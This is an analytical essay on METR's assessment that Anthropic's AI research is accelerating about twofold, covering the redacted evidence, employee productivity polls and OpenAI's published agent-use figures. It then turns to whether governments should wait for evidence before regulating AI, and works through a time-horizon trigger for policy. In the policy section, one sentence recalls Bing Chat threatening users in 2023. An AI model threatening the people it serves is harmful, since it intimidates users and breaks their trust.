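Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. In the passages that thezvi quotes, METR also lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

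Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests for data and kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could redo Anthropic's calculations, but it had to trust the test scores that went into them.

Most of the METR team estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi, METR hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so its conclusion is more informative than the same conclusion from someone who had predicted one for years.

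### Where the 1.9 comes from

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had climbed the index in two periods:

acceleration = points per year after October 2025 ÷ points per year before.

In one year, Anthropic had apparently made as much progress as it would have made in 1.9 years at its earlier pace (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

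That interval understates our uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. This is Gregory Lewis's problem of scales without equal units. Stretching the top of the index makes both recent gains and the acceleration look larger.

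A ratio can also be high because the earlier rate was low. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR explained the difference by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic hasn't put the brakes on AI").

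Three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October, make it harder to believe that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate hasn't changed. Someone who looks only at the company's public models can still argue this. The unreleased models also account for the rise from the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model to METR's 1.9. The forecaster Peter Wildeford concludes that the acceleration is visible only if you count the internal models. If he is right, outsiders couldn't have found it by testing the public ones.

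### How much of it is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but several other explanations remain. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration in its own measures to the arrival of reasoning models.

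METR guesses that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration, but it also thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, and the measured acceleration starts in October 2025. If METR is right on both points, AI must have later become the main cause of a speed-up that began largely for other reasons. This could well have happened, since Anthropic's models improved a great deal during the year. But a single slope fitted to the whole period can't show such a change, and some of the evidence METR used to decide between the explanations is redacted.

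For forecasts of an intelligence explosion, future bottlenecks matter even more than the past rate of progress. METR saw no sign that a lack of computing power, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information, and that it wasn't confident in its current view. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

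### Twelve times as fast at your desk

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. A few months earlier, they had said about half that for Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People had voted with emoji, which takes no thought, and METR's own 2025 trial had caught programmers believing they were faster with AI when they were slower. But even a perfectly accurate answer about one person's work wouldn't give the speed of the company. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes

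1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. With s at 12, the whole doubles when p is about 55%. The remaining 45% might be waiting for a training run, or working out what the last one meant. In that case even infinitely fast assistance would raise the total only to 2.2. So the polls are compatible with METR's estimate, but they are compatible with many other estimates too, because nobody has measured p.

People may also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to leave out some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. If those were the least promising experiments, running them twelve times as fast doesn't make the work twelve times as valuable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become ranged from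 1.4 to 2 times.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test for such claims. If AI makes staff four times as productive, the company should be indifferent between keeping the AI and having all staff work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. The writer considered a fourfold gain in that sense very unlikely.

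Counting code avoids the self-reports but has its own problems. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and in all of them coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. He had to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which looks generous because Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code grew many times more than finished releases did.

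### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

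Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, and so increase the risks METR worries about. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

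This is a good reason to hide how Anthropic achieved the speed-up but a weaker reason to hide its size, although the two can be hard to separate. A competitor who saw a chart of how efficiently each model learned, for example, would know that some large improvement was there to be found. METR said it couldn't clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered.

METR conceded that "the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal". Naam called the redactions "irresponsible" for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress. Others found it contradictory that Anthropic calls for a slowdown while it accelerates. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having despite them, and suggested that Congress ask for the full version.

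He also reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That inference is risky because METR said only that the hidden evidence was the most informative, and added that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Assuming the worst about this evidence is a guess, and so is assuming that it contains nothing significant.

### The company's own verdicts

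METR has also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

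The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any of the errors discussed above, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. A rule like this needs a more precise measurement than anyone has, so whoever makes the measurement has a lot of freedom to decide whether the rule applies.

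The understatement also fits poorly with the theory that AI companies exaggerate to attract investors. Anthropic published the less impressive version in August, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It may have been cautious, or it may have wanted to avoid triggering its own policy.

An earlier review shows more clearly what outsiders can contribute. In May 2026 METR examined the section of Anthropic's February report in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the argument rested on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, when AI might speed research up substantially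 long before that. Six months later, METR believed it had found such a speed-up at Anthropic.

METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests had since supported it and several months had passed without any public report of the model automating a key field. METR judged the argument separately from the conclusion, which people who argue about AI risk often fail to do.

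Publishing such a flawed survey isn't enough to fix it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. A public reader could have criticised the reasoning but would have struggled to spot the miscounted answer.

### OpenAI's published figures

OpenAI has chosen to publish much more. It issued its first report on research acceleration in September and a longer one in November. It also argues that AI companies should have to track and report signs of recursive self-improvement.

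The November report covers what goes into research, how researchers work and what comes out. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Daily use per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-days, each equal to eight hours of continuous agent work, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

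OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with the agents are worth about as much as ten without them, so the agents multiply each person's value by about 1.7, far less than twelve. The question is hypothetical and the staff work at a different company, but I trust this number more than the emoji polls because the question makes people think about what they would lose.

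People still supplied nearly all the important ideas, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes a small change between two models. The researchers responsible for the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every main idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with the coding agent, and one said that his own idea worked well only after the agent suggested a modification.

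Despite all this activity, OpenAI's version of the capabilities index has risen only about 17% faster than Epoch's, at 16.4 points a year compared with 14. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity doesn't by itself establish faster progress. Much of the growth in agent use is also so recent that any models built with its help may not be finished yet.

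The 1.17 figure is not directly comparable with METR's 1.9, so the difference does not show that one of the companies is wrong. METR's figure compares Anthropic with the company's own past. The 14 points describe the leading models of the whole industry, over a period that overlaps with OpenAI's, so any recent acceleration is partly reflected in both numbers. Anthropic also had further to catch up. The fairest comparison would use OpenAI's own rate before August 2025, include its internal models and follow METR's method.

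OpenAI's openness also has a weakness, because the company decided what to measure and how to grade it. It warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, but a reader can't tell by how much, whereas METR could have asked.

### What would make the findings checkable?

The data most worth publishing are the benchmark scores behind an index and the date each internal model came into use. Anyone with these can repeat the calculation under different assumptions and see why the answer ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. They show how fast a company is moving but reveal much less about how it does so. Companies could publish more sensitive evidence later, once competitors have less to gain from it, but if progress has doubled in speed, as much would happen during a one-year delay as used to happen in two years.

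When evidence has to stay secret, a second team of evaluators would help more than another assurance from the first. METR and Anthropic were both unsure how to interpret what they saw, so the second team should include people who doubt that AI research is accelerating. If they read the same 100 pages and also found a factor of about two, outsiders would have a much better reason to believe it. If they found 1.2 instead, that would show that the result depends on who reads the evidence.

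Access has improved somewhat. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an October agreement, separate from the eleven-week assessment, that gives six METR employees roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings and can demand only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. But evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's approval to publish. Shortly before, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

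Companies choose their evaluators, and an evaluator they stop inviting has nothing left to evaluate. This is a more serious conflict of interest than money. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for these assessments, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges free access and computing credits from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. METR criticised Anthropic in May and was back by August, so there is no sign that depending on invitations has softened its judgement. A less established group might be more cautious about criticising a company. Rules could require that someone other than the company picks the evaluator, that the evaluator discloses gifts and shareholdings, and that a critical report isn't grounds for ending access.

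Repeating a measurement helps even when the measurement is poor. If employees always exaggerate their speed-up by the same factor, the change from one survey to the next is still informative. This comparison works only if the company keeps the same method or applies any new method to the old months too. Repeated measurement wouldn't settle the dispute over the scale of the index, because a stretched scale would distort the new data too.

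Outsiders could check more if companies published their forecasts in advance. Anthropic showed METR its predictions for a future model, and it could publish such predictions for each benchmark before the model is finished. METR's survey allows a similar test on a smaller scale. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work twice as valuable in March 2026 and forecast that it would make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. METR can ask them again then, using the same wording.

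## Should governments wait for evidence before acting?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows how dangerous it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), led by Yoshua Bengio with more than 100 experts writing or advising, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

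The dilemma is hard to escape because the evidence goes out of date quickly. That report, published in February 2026, estimated that AI agents could reliably complete tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By April, a model could complete tasks of more than three hours at the 80% success rate used in METR's measure.

Waiting makes sense only if better evidence is coming and the government can still act when it arrives, and neither is certain. Forecasters who were worried about AI causing human extinction and forecasters who were sceptical looked for questions that could settle their disagreement. The answer to one of the best questions they found would have closed only about 5% of the gap between them, so a government that waits for them to agree may wait indefinitely.

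### The case for waiting

The argument for waiting is strongest when a rule imposes a heavy burden that falls much more on some people than on others. A ban on releasing AI models openly would mostly hurt the researchers and small companies that build on them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a government owes these people a reason they can examine, and that a forecaster's guess about extinction is not such a reason.

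Bad rules can also do harm that nobody notices. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that large companies can afford and start-ups can't, and limits that stop people from using AI for defence. They add that "one cannot count the innovations that were never pursued". That's true, but it's a problem for anyone who wants to base policy on measured effects, because the harm done by regulation is partly conjecture too.

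California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used the argument for waiting in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophes that AI might cause in future. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his statement that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The publication Transformer reported a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy" during the debate, many of them from critics of the bill.

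The evidence then changed twice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of the veto, described growing signs that AI could help novices make weapons. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. But in the laboratory trial that summer, novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than those without it, though the trial was too small to rule out a benefit. A government that responded to each finding might have tightened its rules in 2025 and relaxed them in 2026, when the models were much more capable.

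### Who produces the evidence?

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they object to a high bar of proof because it favours harms that are easy to study and facts that companies choose to publish. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users soon after the company announced it in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published what caused it, so nobody outside the company could learn from it.

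Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can train a language model not to make harmful statements about a demographic group, and can easily test whether they have succeeded. The model may still show subtler biases in the words and ideas it associates with that group, and a regulator who looks only at the test results will miss them.

Unprecedented harms leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say these successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Even if every flight had a 10% chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would happen 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so they were weak evidence of safety. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence that future systems will be safe, because they will be more capable than the ones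 people have used safely.

Many AI researchers work for the companies that new rules would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent 2024 article calling for evidence-based policy had company ties that the article didn't disclose. A note was later added that several of them had other affiliations, without saying which. These ties are a good reason to check the article's argument closely, but the argument could still be right.

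People who warn of catastrophe have biases too. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to AI safety, and that people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. We can't assume that this bias cancels out the companies' bias, because companies influence what researchers measure, while worried forecasters supply many of the probabilities that people use when there are no measurements.

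Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive and process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers can do with their systems, such as by banning the release of a certain model. A process rule limits how they do it, such as by requiring them to register the model or report on its risks. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules now, because those rules reduce the ignorance.

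Narayanan and Kapoor mainly worry about burdensome restrictions, while Casper and colleagues mainly want light reporting duties. Much of their disagreement is therefore only apparent, and people can agree with both.

Open models remain a hard case because nobody can recall a model after its developer has released it, whereas a government can lift a mistaken ban. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of that name, 23% of the best-performing specialised biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. A tool with potential for misuse is still far from being a weapon, as the novices' results suggest. But someone who wants to see actual harm before restricting open models should accept that this evidence would come too late to undo the release.

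### Tobacco, oil and famine

Both sides of this debate cite the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which companies cast doubt on a danger and then demanded more research before anyone acted. They print three unattributed quotations and ask the reader to guess who said what. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from an opponent of climate action in 1990, and one from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but this proves little, because anyone who sincerely thought the evidence was weak would say much the same.

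Supporters of evidence-based policy usually draw a different lesson. Bommasani and colleagues emphasise that tobacco companies suppressed independent research and that the energy industry had documented the risks of climate change internally. If secrecy was the main problem, the public needed more evidence, from people the companies didn't control.

By 1965 smoking had been killing people for decades, and researchers could count the deaths. A government that followed the best available evidence would have acted well before the industry conceded anything. The tobacco case is therefore a strong argument against letting an industry set the standard of proof for its own product, but we can learn little from it about harms that nobody has observed.

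Fossil fuels are a closer parallel to AI, because the worst damage lay in the future and much of the evidence came from models. But those models rested on physics that scientists could test, whereas forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable theory. The ozone layer may be the most useful precedent, because it illustrates how a prediction can justify measurement long before it justifies a ban. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whom Casper and colleagues quote, explain that scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and that the prediction motivated people to check.

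These precedents are also a biased sample, because people cite the warnings that were right. A fair list would include Paul Ehrlich's warning of mass starvation, which was wrong. Fear of overpopulation contributed to repression in several countries, which shows the harm governments can do when they act on an alarming forecast.

AI companies may not behave as tobacco companies did. Bommasani and colleagues stress that many of them have asked for transparency and published safety frameworks, but that it is too early to know whether they will act accordingly. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic let METR study its private data for eleven weeks, then removed most of what METR had found most informative.

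### Rules that produce evidence

A government that lacks evidence can make companies produce it. Casper and colleagues list fifteen ways. These include requiring developers to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, allow outside assessments, and report serious incidents, as well as legally protecting employees who report violations. Bommasani and colleagues recommend similar measures, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers around the world agree on, also supports "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure".

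The rules have to be compulsory because companies otherwise have a reason not to put risks in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in a lawsuit. If every developer has to document its risks, a company is no longer safer staying silent. Courts could also compare a company's precautions with those of its competitors, which would give each company a reason to keep up with the others.

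Incident reporting shows how much detail such a rule needs. Lawmakers have to decide who must report, what counts as an incident and who receives the report. Even then, the number of incidents is hard to interpret on its own. Ten break-ins by AI agents in a thousand runs would be alarming, while ten in a billion might be reassuring, depending on how bad the worst one was. Regulators therefore need to know how much people use the systems, which companies rarely publish in full.

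The European Union's AI Act already gathers evidence in this way. In a comparison from February 2025, Casper and colleagues credit it with requiring risk assessments, plans to reduce the risks, and reports on how people use the systems after release. The European Commission can start enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to BISI. In the comparison, the Act only partly met the goals of independent assessment and making the documents available, so regulators will learn more from it than the public will.

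Companies object that such duties are a burden and will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do most of the expensive parts, and that if the reports lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers. Their reply is convincing for large companies, though small ones may find the paperwork harder to handle. A more serious worry is that politicians will collect reports and do nothing with them.

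### Measures that are useful anyway

Cheap measures also need less agreement about the risk. A measure is worth its cost, on average, if

p × e × L > C,

where p is the probability of a disaster, L is the damage it would do, e is the share of that damage the measure would prevent, and C is the cost of the measure. Suppose that the disaster would cost $1 trillion. A rule that costs $1 billion and prevents a tenth of the damage is worthwhile if p is above 1%. A rule that costs $10 million and prevents a hundredth is worthwhile if p is above 0.1%. Two people who put the probability at 0.4% and 3% will disagree about the expensive rule, but both should accept the cheap one.

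This reasoning fails when the possible loss is enormous. If L is a thousand times larger, the expensive rule becomes worthwhile at a probability of one in 100,000, and no forecaster can reliably tell that from zero. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use this kind of argument to defend almost any amount of precaution.

Governments can avoid the problem by starting with measures that would be useful even if AI posed no new danger. Secure software keeps out human hackers as well as AI agents. Checks on who buys biological materials would also hinder poisoners who don't use AI. Sarma and colleagues also include technical experts in government and the ability to test AI systems, which are valuable whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. But they admit that many of these preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest timelines are right.

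Support for people who lose their jobs belongs in the same category. Sarma and colleagues say that governments can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages before they pay out more, but must build the system years in advance. Economists still disagree about whether AI or remote work explains the fall in employment among young people in occupations exposed to AI, but unemployment insurance can help these young people in either case.

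### A trigger, worked through

Costly measures remain the hardest to time. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments choose observable signs in advance that would make them reassess their plans. This lets people who disagree about when something will happen agree on what to do if it does. One of their examples is AI doing more than half of AI research, but outsiders can't measure that. Another is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, which is easier to turn into a working trigger. They don't specify the details, but a government could choose these:

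- **Indicator:** the time horizon on software tasks at 50% success, measured as METR does it.
- **Threshold:** 80 hours, or two working weeks.
- **Who measures:** a government institute with access to models before release, and METR as a check.
- **Response:** a review, within a month, of every policy that assumes slow progress, and a duty on developers to let outsiders test new models before using them widely.

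The date when models cross the threshold depends heavily on the success rate and the doubling time. The table starts from METR's estimates for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

| Success rate | Horizon in April 2026 | Doublings to 80 hours | Crossed if each takes 89 days | Crossed if each takes 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours | 2.2 | October 2026 | June 2027 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 4.7 | June 2027 | October 2028 |

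The trend line for 50% success reaches the threshold in October 2026 at the faster rate. Nobody could confirm this with the tasks METR had in the spring, because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A government that chooses a trigger also has to fund a test that is reliable at the threshold.

The trigger could also work as planned and the rule still come too late. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, evaluators need three months to measure it, and lawmakers need a year to pass a rule. By the time the rule took effect, 18 months after the company started using the model, the horizon would have grown to about 550 hours at the slower rate and 5,700 hours, or nearly three working years, at the faster one.

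To have the rule ready when models reach a horizon H*, the government has to set the trigger at

H* × 2^(−D/d),

where D is the total delay and d is the doubling time. For 80 hours and a delay of 18 months, that is 11.5 hours at the slower rate and 1.1 hours at the faster one. On METR's central estimates, models had passed both by April 2026. It is therefore already too late to begin from scratch with this threshold. Lawmakers could instead pass the rule now and leave it dormant until the trigger fires. The delay would then be six months, in which the horizon would grow two- to fourfold.

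Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They point out that AI has passed professional examinations and reached the ceiling of one benchmark after another without any dramatic change in policy, and that people argue about what a threshold means as soon as a system crosses it. Their caution is reasonable for disruptive responses, since METR's tasks are tidier than real work and a high score could be a false alarm. But a review without consequences is easy to ignore. A sensible compromise is for governments to make the less disruptive responses automatic, such as access for outside testers, and to decide on a ban or a pause at the time.

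Whoever measures the indicator must also be able to test models that companies haven't released. Sarma and colleagues say a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if no one can buy it. In the example above, an evaluator who sees only released models starts three months late, and at the faster rate the horizon doubles in those three months.
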